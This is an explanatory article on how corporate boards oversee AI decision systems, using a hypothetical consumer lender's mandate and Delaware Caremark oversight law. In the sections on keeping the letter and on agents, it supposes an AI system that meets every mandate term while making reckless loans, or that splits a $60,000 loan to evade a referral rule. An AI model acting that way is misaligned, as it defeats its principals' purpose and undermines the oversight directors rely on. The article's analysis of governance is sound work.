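# Corporate board oversight of AI decision systems and the role of external algorithm auditors

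## What does a board do, and what changes when AI makes the decisions?

A board of directors is legally responsible for managing a company or overseeing those who manage it. Companies increasingly let software make decisions that managers and their staff used to make. An AI decision system is software that makes decisions for a company, or in practice settles them. The term covers both credit-scoring models and agents, which are programs that plan and carry out their own steps towards a goal. Directors remain legally responsible when their company uses these systems. Some companies and lawmakers have turned for help to external algorithm auditors, people or firms that examine an AI decision system against stated criteria and report a conclusion.

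### Shareholders, directors and managers

Shareholders have a claim on whatever profit remains after the company has paid everyone else. They elect the directors but do not run the business. According to the American law textbook on Open Casebook, only the board has authority over daily operations.

Delaware's *General Corporation Law*, which governs most large American companies, lets directors manage the business themselves or direct others who manage it. Directors of large companies do the latter, appointing a chief executive who runs the company full time with the other senior managers. Shareholders can usually remove directors by majority vote, with or without cause.

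Some countries split the board's job between two bodies. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states that publishes principles of corporate governance, describes systems in which a supervisory board, often including employee representatives, oversees a management board of executives. The oversight role is much the same whether a company has one board or two.

American boards are small and consist mostly of outsiders. Spencer Stuart (2025), a firm that recruits executives and directors, read the filings of 488 companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. The average board had 10.7 members, 9.2 of them independent, meaning they were not employees and had no material tie to the company or its managers. On 65% of the boards, the chief executive was the only member who was not independent. In *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*, which covers a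 wider range of US public companies, Jones (2025) found that most boards have eight to twelve directors and three or four committees.

A board keeps fairly few decisions for itself. In the OECD's principles, these include strategy, annual budgets, large acquisitions, the choice and pay of top executives, and how much risk of which kinds the company will accept. Some major transactions also need shareholders' consent, according to *The Delaware Way*, a guide on the state's website. The board leaves nearly everything else to managers and their staff, such as setting prices, hiring clerks, and deciding on loan applications.

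### Why companies have boards

The managers of a large company are mostly handling other people's money, and their interests can differ from the owners'. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, gave economists their standard way of describing the problem. A principal engages an agent to perform some service and hands over some authority to decide. If both pursue their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. Agency costs are the losses and expenses that follow, and Jensen and Meckling define them as a sum:

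*agency costs = monitoring by the principal + bonding by the agent + residual loss*

A loan manager whose bonus grows with the number of loans has a reason to approve borrowers who will not repay. The owners can pay someone to check the files, or set rules about who may borrow. Jensen and Meckling count both as monitoring, which includes budgets, pay schemes and operating rules as well as observation. The manager can offer to return the bonus if the loans go bad, which is bonding. The loss from bad loans that still get through is the residual loss. Eliminating it is not worthwhile for the owners, because at some point another dollar spent on checking prevents less than a dollar of loss.

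Shareholders are badly placed to do this monitoring themselves, so they leave it to directors. Armour and Eidenmüller (2020), in *Self-Driving Corporations?*, give the usual explanation that numerous shareholders with small stakes cannot readily coordinate to monitor the managers. A shareholder who holds a ten-thousandth of the shares and spends $1,000 on monitoring bears the whole cost but receives only a ten-thousandth of the benefit.

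Directors cost money too. Spencer Stuart puts average pay for an outside director of an S&P 500 company at $336,352 a year, or about $3 million for nine. Directors are also agents themselves, so a board reduces one agency problem but introduces a smaller one. Adam Smith wrote in 1776, in a passage Jensen and Meckling quote at the start of their article, that company directors could not be expected to watch over "other people's money" as anxiously as partners watch over their own.

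Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, looked at how this watching fits into a company's ordinary work. They break a decision into four steps:

- initiation, in which someone proposes it;
- ratification, in which someone approves it;
- implementation, in which someone carries it out;
- monitoring, in which someone measures the results and rewards or penalises those responsible.

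Fama and Jensen hypothesise that organisations whose decision makers do not bear the financial consequences of their decisions survive by having some people propose and carry out decisions and others approve and monitor them. A chief executive proposes an acquisition and carries it out, while the board approves it and later reviews the results. They expect the same separation at lower levels of a large company, where a loan officer might propose a loan and a credit manager approve it.

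### Three degrees of AI involvement

AI can assist a person who makes the decision, recommend a decision that takes effect once a person approves it, or decide alone. When it decides alone, the software proposes, approves and executes the decision, and people only monitor it.

Boards' own use of AI in 2025 and 2026 provides an example of each. The first is assistance. Lloyds Banking Group acknowledged in April 2026 that it uses an AI agent to support boardroom work, and its directors and executives reportedly use it to plan agendas and analyse material before meetings (Birchall, 2026, *Bots in the boardroom*). Other software drafts minutes from a recording of the meeting, though the law firm Goodwin's *Governing the Board's Own Use of AI* (2026) describes this practice as still far from widespread. Goodwin advises that a person verify and approve every draft before it enters the company's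 record, which makes the software's text a recommendation. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, appointed an AI system called SKAI to its board with a vote in 2025. The fund's chief executive told Birchall's magazine, *Fortune*, that SKAI "voted on all the items" at its first meeting. The country's financial regulator considers the appointment unlawful, and SKAI remains as a pilot. SKAI is an imperfect example of AI deciding alone, since a single vote need not settle what a board does.

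The middle degree can shift in practice to the software making the decision. A loan officer with time to read the file can turn down the software's recommendation, but one who must clear hundreds of files an hour has left the decision to the software, whatever the procedure manual says. The definition of an AI decision system therefore includes software that makes the decision in practice, even if a person formally makes it.

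AI agents can now complete tasks with many steps, such as writing, running and correcting a computer program, without a person approving each step. How much they do unattended in a company depends on the permissions its managers set, which can range from drafting a letter to making a payment.

The boardroom examples also show how easy it is to confuse directors' use of AI for their own work, such as summarising papers, testing management's arguments and drafting minutes, with their oversight of AI that runs part of the business. For example, Birchall reports that 49% of directors say their boards are reviewing which decisions people should continue to make as AI improves. Jørgensen (2026), in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*, gives the same 49%, but for *board* decisions that should remain human-led. In Birchall's version, directors are asking what the company may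 automate, while in Jørgensen's they are asking what they may automate in their own meetings.

Board oversight of AI decision systems concerns the company's automated decisions. It extends to the directors' own AI tools only when directors rely on them to monitor those decisions. On Goodwin's analysis, if a director learns about the lending software only through an AI summary of a management report, the summarising tool becomes part of the board's own reporting system and needs the same approval and periodic review that directors demand of management's systems.

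### A lender that decides 10,000 applications a day

A consumer lender's AI system might decide 10,000 loan applications a day without a person approving each one. If the lender's board meets every 90 days, the system makes 900,000 decisions between meetings.

Directors have little time by comparison. In a survey by Spencer Stuart (2024), US public company directors reported spending an average of 242 hours a year on board work, including preparation and travel, while directors of private companies reported 148. According to Sikora (2025) in *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*, a survey by the National Association of Corporate Directors shows a rise from under 250 hours to over 300 in a decade. Sikora doubts that the number can go much higher before people question whether such directors are still independent.

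A director of the lender who works 242 hours a year has about 60 hours between meetings, or roughly a quarter of a second for each of the 900,000 decisions the system makes in that time. Ten directors who divided the files and did nothing else would have about two and a half seconds per decision. Meeting more often would change little. The median S&P 500 board met six times in the year Spencer Stuart examined, and on that schedule the lender's system would still make about 600,000 decisions between meetings.

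All of this would have been the same in kind with human loan officers, since no board of a large lender ever read the files one by one. But the lender has lost the layer of people between the board and the decisions. Several hundred loan officers make different mistakes, and some notice when a rule produces absurd refusals and complain. The OECD recommends that boards oversee a confidential channel through which employees can report unlawful behaviour, but such a channel is of little use for decisions that no employee sees. A single model also repeats its mistake wherever the same conditions recur. An error in one application in a hundred affects 100 people a day and 9,000 by the next board meeting.

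Armour and Eidenmüller also saw benefits for owners. Software has no personal interest in a bonus, and they expected automated decisions to reduce agency costs because such processes "do not lack fidelity". But they expected discretion to move to the people who build and test the systems. Fewer people would make those choices, and each choice would have larger consequences, so more of the oversight would fall to those at the top of the company. Their point about discretion and oversight has held up better than their point about fidelity. A scoring model is optimized for the target its builders set, but that target may be a poor proxy for what the owners want or the law allows. When an agent chooses its own steps, somebody also has to check whether it is working toward the target it was given.

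The lender's board therefore moves from approving loans to approving the rules the system follows. Directors or the managers under them can approve a written mandate that sets out what the system is to pursue, the limits it must respect, and when it must stop or refer a decision to a person. They then monitor the system. Directors already have a similar legal duty, the duty of oversight, which requires them to make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system and act on its warnings.

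Many directors doubt that their boards are equipped to oversee AI. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 71% of about 600 directors of US public companies named AI among the skills their board needs to strengthen for better oversight. Only 27% rated specialised expertise, in AI or other fields, as very important in choosing the next director, while 81% gave that rating to fit with the board's culture. These are directors' opinions of their own boards and do not measure how well the boards oversee AI. Spencer Stuart argues that a director who has led a company through a digital overhaul may be more useful than a technical expert.

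### The chain of checks

Since directors cannot inspect the decisions, they depend on people who can. At the lender, the lending department runs the system, tracks default rates, handles complaints and decides when the model needs retraining. A separate risk and compliance team sets limits, such as on the share of loans to heavily indebted borrowers, and monitors whether lending stays within them. Internal auditors, who are employees but do not run the system, test whether the controls work as the other departments say they do. The external auditor, an outside accounting firm, examines the company's financial statements.

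Their findings go to the audit committee, a group of directors appointed by the board. The OECD considers it good practice for internal auditors to report to an independent audit committee, which also manages the relationship with the external auditor. The head of lending then cannot soften a finding about the lending system before directors read it. In Spencer Stuart's S&P 500 sample, these committees held an average of 8.1 meetings a year, one more meeting than the full boards. Some companies add a risk committee. Under the OECD's principles, the full board is still ultimately responsible for overseeing risk management and for the integrity of the reporting systems.

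Most of the information that passes along the chain comes from management, a weakness that predates AI. Jørgensen, who works for Board Intelligence, a company that sells software to boards, describes directors as part-time overseers who rely heavily on information from managers. External audits partly address this weakness. Jensen and Meckling's theory predicts that managers will hire independent auditors voluntarily, because investors who cannot trust a company's accounts will pay less for its shares.

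But financial accounts reveal only some of an AI decision system's faults. If the lender's system approves someone who then fails to repay, the accounts record the loss, but if it refuses someone who would have repaid, there is no loan to record. The accounts also do not show that the system refuses one group of applicants more often than another without good reason, unless a lawsuit or a fine follows. An accounting firm can examine the lender's financial statements carefully and miss both faults. To find them, someone has to examine the decisions themselves, including the refusals.

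## Why might a board turn from setting strategy to supervising a mandate?

Anyone who examines the lender's decisions needs a standard to judge them against. A credit manager could judge a loan officer's work against experience and a policy manual full of words like "prudent", but software needs more exact instructions, and somebody has to choose them. Armour and Eidenmüller argue that this choice will become the central question of corporate governance as algorithms take over more of a company's decisions.

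### From disloyal managers to badly chosen goals

Their argument starts from the agency problem between managers and owners. They argue that an algorithm optimises a goal function, a formula that scores possible outcomes, rather than acting in good or bad faith. If that is right, a company that replaces managers with software can worry less about loyalty but has to worry more about whether the formula rewards the right thing.

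Company law has mostly left the goal vague. German law tells a management board to act in the "best interests of the company" and gives it leeway in deciding what that means. Human managers can work out the meaning case by case, or never work it out. A company that sets a goal function has to decide in advance. Armour and Eidenmüller list some of the questions it must answer: how much the share price should count, over what time horizon, which other goals to pursue, how to measure them, and which should take priority when they conflict. They expect these questions to be easier to answer where shareholders' returns are the only goal than where a company must also serve employees, customers and the public.

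A badly chosen goal also does more damage when software pursues it rigidly. Armour and Eidenmüller ask whether anyone would want a nuclear power plant run by a company that has no human managers and aims mainly to raise its share price in the short term. They suggest that lawmakers define a range of permissible goals and dissolve any algorithm-run company that pursues a goal outside it.

Armour and Eidenmüller expected full automation to come first in what they call self-driving subsidiaries, which do one narrow job each and have software in place of human managers. One of their examples is a self-driving taxi that is its own company, with software that takes orders and bills passengers as well as steering the car. A narrow job suits software that outperforms people at one thing and does worse at many others. The separate company also shields the parent company from the taxi's debts, which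 gives the owners a reason to take too much risk. Armour and Eidenmüller propose strict liability and compulsory insurance to counter this.

The parent company still has a board, and investors can hold its directors to account for letting software run the subsidiary. The software dispatches the taxis, but the directors can set its objective and check that the software follows it. The lender's board is in much the same position, whether or not the lender puts its AI system into a separate company.

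Armour and Eidenmüller did not expect software to take over strategy soon, because the machine learning they described needs many past examples of the same question. A lender has plenty of loan applications to learn from, but companies rarely decide whether to enter a new market, and the decision differs from one company to the next. On their account, directors keep the strategic questions, which now include what to write in the mandate.

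### The lender's mandate

The lender's board might approve a mandate with five terms:

- maximise risk-adjusted return;
- keep expected defaults at or below 4% of approved loans;
- keep the impact ratio, which is one group's approval rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, at or above 0.8;
- refer any application for more than $50,000 to a person;
- suspend lending if results breach the default limit or the impact-ratio limit over a period that the board fixes, until an authorised person restarts it.

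The first three terms make up what mathematicians call a constrained optimisation problem. The system looks for the approval rule *x* that will

*maximise: expected profit(x) − λ × risk(x)*

*subject to: D(x) ≤ 0.04 and I(x) ≥ 0.8*

Here *D* is the expected share of approved loans that will default, *I* is the lowest impact ratio of any group, and λ (lambda) is the amount of expected profit the lender will give up to reduce risk by one unit. The system maximizes the objective within the constraints, so no amount of extra profit makes up for breaching one. If the board had instead subtracted a charge for each default from the objective, the system could accept any number of defaults as long as the extra profit covered the charges. The last two terms of the mandate remove decisions from the system altogether.

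Suppose the system approves 6,000 of a day's 10,000 applications. The default limit then allows 240 expected defaults. If the group with the highest approval rate has 60% of its applications approved, every other group must have at least 48% approved.

Analysts can estimate a great deal of what goes into these terms, but they cannot derive the terms themselves from data.

| Term | What analysts can estimate | What the board has to decide |
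|---|---|---|
| Risk-adjusted return | Expected profit and how much it could vary | How much profit to give up for safety, and over how many years to count it |
| Defaults at or below 4% | Each applicant's chance of defaulting | How much harm to borrowers and the lender to accept |
| Impact ratio at or above 0.8 | Each group's approval rate | How large a gap between groups to accept, within what the law allows |
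| Referral above $50,000 | Error rates by loan size, and the staff that referrals need | Which mistakes are serious enough to need a person |
| Stop rule | How often chance alone would trigger it | Whether to risk needless suspensions or late ones |

The default limit is also a decision about borrowers, although it looks like the most technical of these constraints. At a high enough interest rate, a loan can be profitable on average even when the borrower is quite likely to default, and a system that only maximised return would approve it. The lender's profit includes its own loss on the loan but not the harm to the borrower, so the board has to use the limit to account for that harm. Analysts can calculate how much profit the lender gives up under each constraint, for example by working out how much more it would earn with a limit of 5%, but directors still have to decide whether the extra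 money justifies the extra defaults.

Some technical choices in building a model are also value judgments. Armour and Eidenmüller note that data scientists can measure a model's success in several ways, some focused on false positives and others on false negatives. At the lender, a false positive might be an approved applicant who defaults, and a false negative a rejected applicant who would have repaid. Choosing the measure therefore means deciding how many good borrowers to turn away to avoid one bad one. If the board does not decide this, a data scientist will, perhaps without noticing.

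### Keeping the letter and missing the purpose

A system can meet every term of this mandate and still make loans that the directors would never have approved, because the default limit is an average. Of the 6,000 loans in a day, 5,500 could go to borrowers with a 1% chance of defaulting and 500 to borrowers with a 37% chance. The expected defaults would be 55 plus 185, or 240, which is exactly 4% of the loans. The board meant to run a cautious lender, but 500 of its loans each day would be reckless. If those 500 borrowers pay enough interest, a system that maximises return will favour loans to them.

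The other terms have similar gaps. An applicant who wants $60,000 could receive two loans of $30,000 without a person reviewing either. The impact ratio counts approvals, so a small, expensive loan to someone in a disadvantaged group raises it as much as a good loan. The default limit depends on the system's forecasts, so a model that underestimates defaults will appear to comply. The board can close each gap with another term, such as a cap on any single borrower's chance of default, but only after someone identifies the gap.

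*Corporate Technologies and the Tech Nirvana Fallacy* (Enriques and Zetzsche, 2020) cites a 2019 study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of online advertisements for careers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. The designers of the algorithm that placed the advertisements intended it to be neutral between men and women. But showing one to a woman cost more than showing it to a man, so a given budget reached more men. Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that any algorithm that simply optimises cost-effectiveness will deliver advertisements in an apparently discriminatory way.

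The algorithm minimised costs as designed, with no instruction to prefer men, but prices that the designers did not control prevented neutral delivery. The case is a good argument for the third term of the lender's mandate, the minimum impact ratio. The algorithm could have followed an instruction to ignore gender perfectly and still produced the same result, because such an instruction restricts only the inputs to a decision. A minimum impact ratio restricts the outcomes, and a comparable limit on how many men and women saw the advertisements would have exposed the problem.

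But a limit on outcomes only works if someone measures those outcomes. Armour and Eidenmüller warn of "dashboard myopia", excessive attention to what a company can easily quantify, such as its share price, turnover and short-term risks. Companies had this tendency long before AI, but machine learning may make it worse, because a model can only be as good as its measurable target, and long-term risks, ethical implications and effects on outsiders are hard to turn into one. The lender's directors could see good results on all three measures for years while defaulting borrowers lost their homes. Adding more measures helps, but each has its own gaps, and the directors have to decide how to rank it against the rest.

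### Managers still choose the system

Enriques and Zetzsche argue that technology will not eliminate the agency problem. They mainly criticize scholars who predicted that it would cure the old problems of corporate governance and leave boards with little to do. In their view, these scholars commit the "tech nirvana fallacy" by comparing an imagined world of perfect machines with the real world of imperfect people. People still write, buy and adjust the software, so Enriques and Zetzsche want directors to ask whether the person who selects or controls it has a conflict of interest.

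At most companies, the person who controls the AI system is a manager. The head of information technology usually reports to the chief executive or the finance chief, and software suppliers have reason to please the managers who sign their contracts. Enriques and Zetzsche give the example of executive pay, where an algorithm could process all the available information perfectly and still design the package that best suits whoever controls the process. They also worry that directors will become less suspicious. An experienced director knows to second-guess figures that a chief executive has selected, but may find it harder to doubt figures from a supposedly objective machine.

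Enriques and Zetzsche write mainly about governance software, such as tools for setting pay or monitoring compliance, and exclude software for sales and production, but their point about control also applies to the lender. Suppose the head of lending earns a bonus on loan volume and has to choose between two forecasting models. For the same set of loans, one predicts defaults of 3.9% and the other 4.3%. Only the first forecast falls within the mandate's 4% limit, so the bonus gives the head of lending a reason to choose that model even if the other is more accurate. The limit on the software does little to restrain the person who chooses its forecasting model. A mandate must therefore also specify who may choose, test and change the system, and that should be someone whose pay does not depend on what it forecasts.

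The two sides are closer than they first appear, and disagree mostly about how soon loyalty stops mattering. Armour and Eidenmüller accept that total agency costs may only "change shape", and they cite Enriques and Zetzsche on the choices that go into setting up and testing a system. In a summary of their article, *Corporate Technologies and the Fallacy of Tech Nirvana* (2020), Enriques and Zetzsche accept that machines might solve the core problems of corporate governance once people give up control to them, but add that people would then have more pressing worries. For a company like the lender, where managers choose and tune the system, Enriques and Zetzsche have the stronger argument.

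Some of their other objections are now outdated. In 2020 they argued that software could not handle matters that call for discretion, partly because they pictured it applying yes-or-no rules. Language models can now weigh the details of a complaint and explain a proposed response. But the argument about conflicts of interest does not depend on how capable the software is, because a more capable system serves a self-interested manager just as well.

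Their point about incomplete contracts also still holds. Nobody can write an agreement that covers everything that might happen to a company, so boards exist partly to fill the gaps as events occur. A mandate is incomplete for the same reason. The lender's mandate doesn't cover what to do if a flood destroys a region's jobs, or if a competitor's collapse sends it thousands of unfamiliar applicants. Directors who approve a mandate once and then only check compliance with it are no longer filling those gaps, which is part of their job.

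### How much of this is new?

Watson (2021), in *Viewing Artificial Persons in the AI Age Through the Lens of History*, replies to Armour and Eidenmüller that companies have been close to self-driving for centuries. In 1657 a new charter gave the English East India Company a permanent fund of capital, controlled by directors whom the shareholders could no longer overrule. On Watson's account, boards have worked to grow such funds ever since, and consider employees, customers or the environment only as far as doing so adds value. Watson argues that human directors are already so constrained that replacing them with AI would be "an incremental change" and would leave a company's potential for harm about the same.

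Watson argues persuasively that human directors can also do harm by pursuing a narrow goal. Her claim that AI would make no difference is weaker, because it rests on history and legal form rather than evidence of how human and automated boards behave. She also notes that the law gives directors discretion, which they can use to look beyond short-term profit. Software that optimises a fixed goal has no such discretion unless the mandate provides for it, so Armour and Eidenmüller's worry about rigidity still applies.

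Older research questions whether boards ever set strategy. *The Revolution in Corporate Governance, The Monitoring Board* (Dent, 1981) describes how scholars gave up the "myth" that directors manage large companies. Myles Mace had found in 1971 that boards quickly approved what executives proposed and did not plan even general strategy. Directors lacked the time. The median in a 1978 survey was a little over 70 hours a year, less than a third of what directors now report. They also depended on information that the chief executive controlled and that often arrived too late to digest. Melvin Eisenberg, a law professor, concluded in 1976 that monitoring was the only very important job a board could do, and American companies largely adopted his model.

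Later work mostly agrees. Judge and Talaulicar note in *Board Involvement in the Strategic Decision Making Process* that the law in almost every country makes boards responsible for strategic direction, yet many boards delegate some or all of this work to managers. In *What do Boards Really Do?*, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach had unusually direct evidence in the detailed minutes of a small group of companies controlled by the Israeli government. They classified 67% of the issues the boards discussed as supervisory. Directors disagreed with the chief executive 3.3% of the time, and on 99% of issues they saw only one option.

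In 63% of meetings, those boards asked for more information, took an initiative of their own or voted against the chief executive's position at least once. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, according to *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2012), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation. But they came from a single year in one country, and directors of state-controlled companies have weaker financial incentives than most, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere. The general picture still matches what Mace found in the United States.

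A board that turns from setting strategy to supervising a mandate gives up less than it seems to, because it probably never set much strategy. The standard it uses to judge performance does change. *Board 3.0* (Gilson and Gordon, 2019) describes today's directors as "thinly informed" and heavily reliant on the share price to judge how managers are doing. A mandate requires directors to say beforehand what they will count as success, which many boards have not done for human managers.

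The 99% figure is a warning about how such a mandate might come about. If the head of lending presents a finished document with the 4% limit already in it and the directors approve it, they have made none of the value judgments in it themselves. To make them, they would need to see what the lender would look like at 3% and 5%, including who would get loans and who would default.

### Agents and the claim that algorithms simply optimise

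Armour and Eidenmüller's argument assumes that software pursues the goal a company gives it. The lender's scoring model fits that description reasonably well. Engineers train it to predict defaults, and a fixed rule turns each prediction into an approval or a refusal. If the results are bad, the fault lies in the target, the data or the rule, where engineers can look for it.

AI agents of 2026 fit it less well. Most run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text. Developers then train them further, partly through reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error from rewards. In 2020 Armour and Eidenmüller thought this technique was practical only where someone could specify every payoff clearly, as in a board game, but developers now use it to train agents for open-ended work such as programming. The developer chooses the rewards, usually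 before the lender has written its mandate, and the lender then instructs the agent in ordinary sentences. The lender's board therefore never sets the goal function that the argument relies on.

An agent's conduct therefore depends on how it interprets the mandate as well as on what the mandate contains. With the applicant who wants $60,000, one agent might see two smaller loans as a way of evading the referral rule and send the case to a person, while another might see them as a helpful solution. Only the first respects the purpose better than a rigid optimiser would. The directors cannot tell from the mandate's wording which kind of agent they have, and this may change when the developer updates the model.

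Using AI agents brings back part of the agency problem that software was supposed to remove. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, whom Enriques and Zetzsche cite, drew a parallel in 2019 between the incomplete contracts that people make with each other and the imperfect reward functions that engineers write for machines. In both cases, someone hands over authority with instructions that cannot cover everything. An AI agent has no financial interest of its own, but its training may have given it tendencies that differ from what the lender's directors intend. Armour and Eidenmüller's conclusion that the choice of goal matters more still holds for agents, but their premise that software simply optimises that goal does not. A board that uses agents therefore has to test how they behave as well as decide what goals to give them.

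The lender can enforce some terms without relying on the agent's interpretation. Its payment software can add up each borrower's loans and refuse to release more than $50,000 without a person's approval. The default limit and the impact ratio are harder to enforce this way because they apply to all the decisions together. An approval that looks reasonable by itself can still push the total over a limit, so someone has to keep a running count.

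## What does the law require of directors, and must they be human?

The lender's directors can leave that running count to a manager or to software, but the law requires them to make a real effort to ensure that it is kept. How much effort is enough depends on where the company is incorporated, which for large American companies is usually Delaware, the legal home of about two-thirds of the Fortune 500.

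Delaware directors owe their company a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the company. Under the business judgment rule, courts leave a board's decision alone if the directors had no conflict of interest, informed themselves, and acted in good faith with a rational business purpose. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Upholds CEO Termination Under the Business Judgment Rule* describes a recent case in which the rule protected a board that dismissed its chief executive during a dispute within the family that owned the company.

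The same rule would protect the lender's directors if they chose a 4% default limit after studying the alternatives, even if the limit turned out badly. But if they never looked at the lending system, there would be no decision to protect, and the duty of oversight would apply instead.

### Two ways to fail

Directors must try in good faith to make sure their company has a reporting system. This duty comes from a case involving Caremark, a healthcare company that federal investigators accused of paying doctors to refer patients. Caremark pleaded guilty to fraud in the 1990s and paid about $250 million, and shareholders sued the directors for letting it happen. In 1996 a judge of the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears company disputes without a jury, approved a settlement that consisted of promises to improve compliance and required no payment from the directors. He thought the shareholders'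 case was weak, but his opinion set out the duty. Lawyers still call lawsuits over this duty "Caremark" claims, as The Irish Times' *Meta trial becomes test of board culpability over corporate scandals* (2025) explains.

Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court adopted this duty and separated two claims. Directors can be liable if they

- never set up any reporting system or controls; or
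- set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring a red flag, which is a warning sign of unlawful or harmful conduct that reaches them and calls for a response.

The directors won that case too. AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions by customers running a fraud. But the bank had a working reporting system, and no red flag had reached the board.

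*Stone* also made oversight part of the duty of loyalty. Patrick Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, explains that most Delaware companies have a charter provision that frees directors from paying damages for carelessness. The provision does not cover disloyalty, so a director who breaches the duty of oversight can be personally liable. But shareholders have to prove bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness.

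Shareholders bring these lawsuits on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. The directors usually ask the judge to dismiss the case before trial, and at that stage the judge assumes the shareholders' factual allegations are true. Most of the famous rulings come from this stage. When a court lets a claim proceed, it has not found that the directors did anything wrong.

### Ice cream, aircraft and credit scores

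For two decades shareholders almost always lost at this stage. That began to change with *Marchand v. Barnhill* in 2019. Blue Bell Creameries, a large American ice cream maker, had sold products contaminated with listeria. Three people died, and recalling all its products nearly bankrupted the company, according to Dechert's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Caremark Claim* (2019). The Court of Chancery at first dismissed the shareholder's claim, reasoning that the shareholder had at best shown that Blue Bell's monitoring did not work as intended, according to National Law Review's *Chancery Court Dismisses Derivative Suit Against Blue Bell Officers and Directors*.

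The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision. Blue Bell's managers had monitored food safety, but the board had no committee for it and no regular process for hearing about it. The company argued that it followed government food-safety rules and that the board discussed operations. The court answered, in a passage quoted in JD Supra's *Blue Bell Failures of Role of the Board*, that following such rules showed only that managers met standard requirements "in a nominal way". The lender's directors could make the same mistake if they heard about loan volumes and profits at every meeting but had no system for learning whether the software discriminates unlawfully.

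*Marchand* also popularised the term "mission critical" for risks that are central to a company's business or legal obligations. Food safety was mission critical for Blue Bell, which mainly made ice cream. *Three Lessons From Three Years* (2023) concludes that the ruling's main effect was to make bad faith easier to infer when directors fail to monitor such a risk. Meson thinks automated credit decisions would "almost certainly" be mission critical at a company where they are core to the business, as they are at the lender.

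The case took almost seven more years to reach trial. A committee of Blue Bell's board investigated, took over the claims and then handed them back to the original shareholder's estate. Meanwhile, the former chief executive pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and paid a fine, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026). The trial ended in late March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors "highly probable", although testimony about the company's reporting system had surprised the judge.

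Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 the Court of Chancery let shareholders' claims against the directors proceed. The board had no committee for aircraft safety, received no regular safety reports and failed to act after the first crash. JD Supra's *Board Oversight and Monitoring* notes that employees' safety complaints reached managers but not senior management. The parties settled for $237.5 million.

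After the two crashes, Boeing created a safety committee of independent directors with relevant expertise, and managers began presenting safety risks at every board meeting. In January 2024, a panel known as a door plug blew off another 737 MAX in flight. Shareholders sued again, but the court dismissed the claims in August 2026. The law firm Wachtell Lipton, which often advises boards, describes the decision in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Delaware Chancery Decision* (2026). Shareholders had argued that nearly every report to the board about manufacturing problems was a red flag the board had ignored, but the judge refused to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty.

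The 2023 *McDonald's* ruling extended the duty to officers, the senior managers who run parts of a company. Shareholders accused the former head of human resources of ignoring signs of sexual harassment. The court held that officers must oversee their own areas and report serious warnings upwards. The court later dismissed the case because the board had tried to fix the company's culture. At the lender, the head of lending and the head of compliance would each owe this duty for their part of the AI system.

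*TransUnion* (2024) is the closest of these cases to the lender's business. TransUnion keeps credit records on consumers and sells credit scores. Shareholders alleged that its directors let it violate a settlement with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, over its marketing. The court dismissed the claim because the board had monitored the company's attempts to comply, and an imperfect attempt is not bad faith. In *Red Flags Everywhere!*, the law firm MoFo still treats the case as a warning that directors who adopt an oversight framework and then stop paying attention may be liable.

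### Why bad faith is hard to prove

Even gross negligence is not enough for liability. In the 2026 Boeing decision, the court wrote that "directors must know that they were not discharging their fiduciary obligations". Directors rarely record such knowledge, so judges have to infer it from other evidence, mostly minutes, board papers and emails. *Conceptualizing Caremark* (2025) argues that most oversight cases depend on this inference.

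Red flags also have to be specific. The Boeing court required warnings "sufficiently similar" to the harm that followed, and many of the warnings the shareholders cited had too little to do with the door plug. According to *Three Lessons From Three Years*, courts have declined to infer bad faith merely because a regulator investigated a company or the company settled without admitting anything. If the lender's board learned that the system misread some pay slips, that would probably not count as a red flag for racial discrimination, but a report of a sharp, unexplained fall in one group's approval rates probably would.

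Shareholders can demand some company documents before they sue, which helps them find out what directors knew. Delaware has since restricted this access, partly because oversight claims were increasing, as Bloomberg Law reports. Some other states make these lawsuits even harder. In Texas, a statute presumes that directors acted in good faith, and shareholders must show fraud, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law.

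### Breaking the law and losing money

Most successful oversight claims involve a company that broke the law or endangered people. Courts have been much less willing to hold directors liable for failing to foresee a business loss. In 2009 the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had ignored signs of the coming mortgage crisis, because judging the risk of loans and investments is a central part of running a bank. Holding directors liable for misjudging that risk would leave little of the business judgment rule.

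Directors' liability is less clear when a technical failure causes the harm. Hackers used SolarWinds software to break into the networks of the company's customers, including government agencies. SolarWinds shareholders claimed that the board had failed to oversee cybersecurity. The court agreed that cybersecurity was mission critical for such a company but dismissed the case in 2022, partly because SolarWinds had not broken any law. *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management*, from Harvard's Safra Center for Ethics, interprets the decision as leaving room for liability without a legal violation in an "extreme hypothetical", and argues that an AI system might one day create such a case.

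The lender's AI system could fail on either side of this line.

| What goes wrong | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| The model misjudges a recession, and defaults exceed the mandate's 4% limit | Business risk, although the board set the limit itself |
| A rival's better model wins the safest borrowers | Business risk |
| The system refuses applicants because of their race | Legal compliance |
| The system gives refused applicants a generic reason where the law requires a specific one | Legal compliance |
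| The impact ratio falls below 0.8 | Not necessarily unlawful, but a possible red flag for unlawful discrimination |

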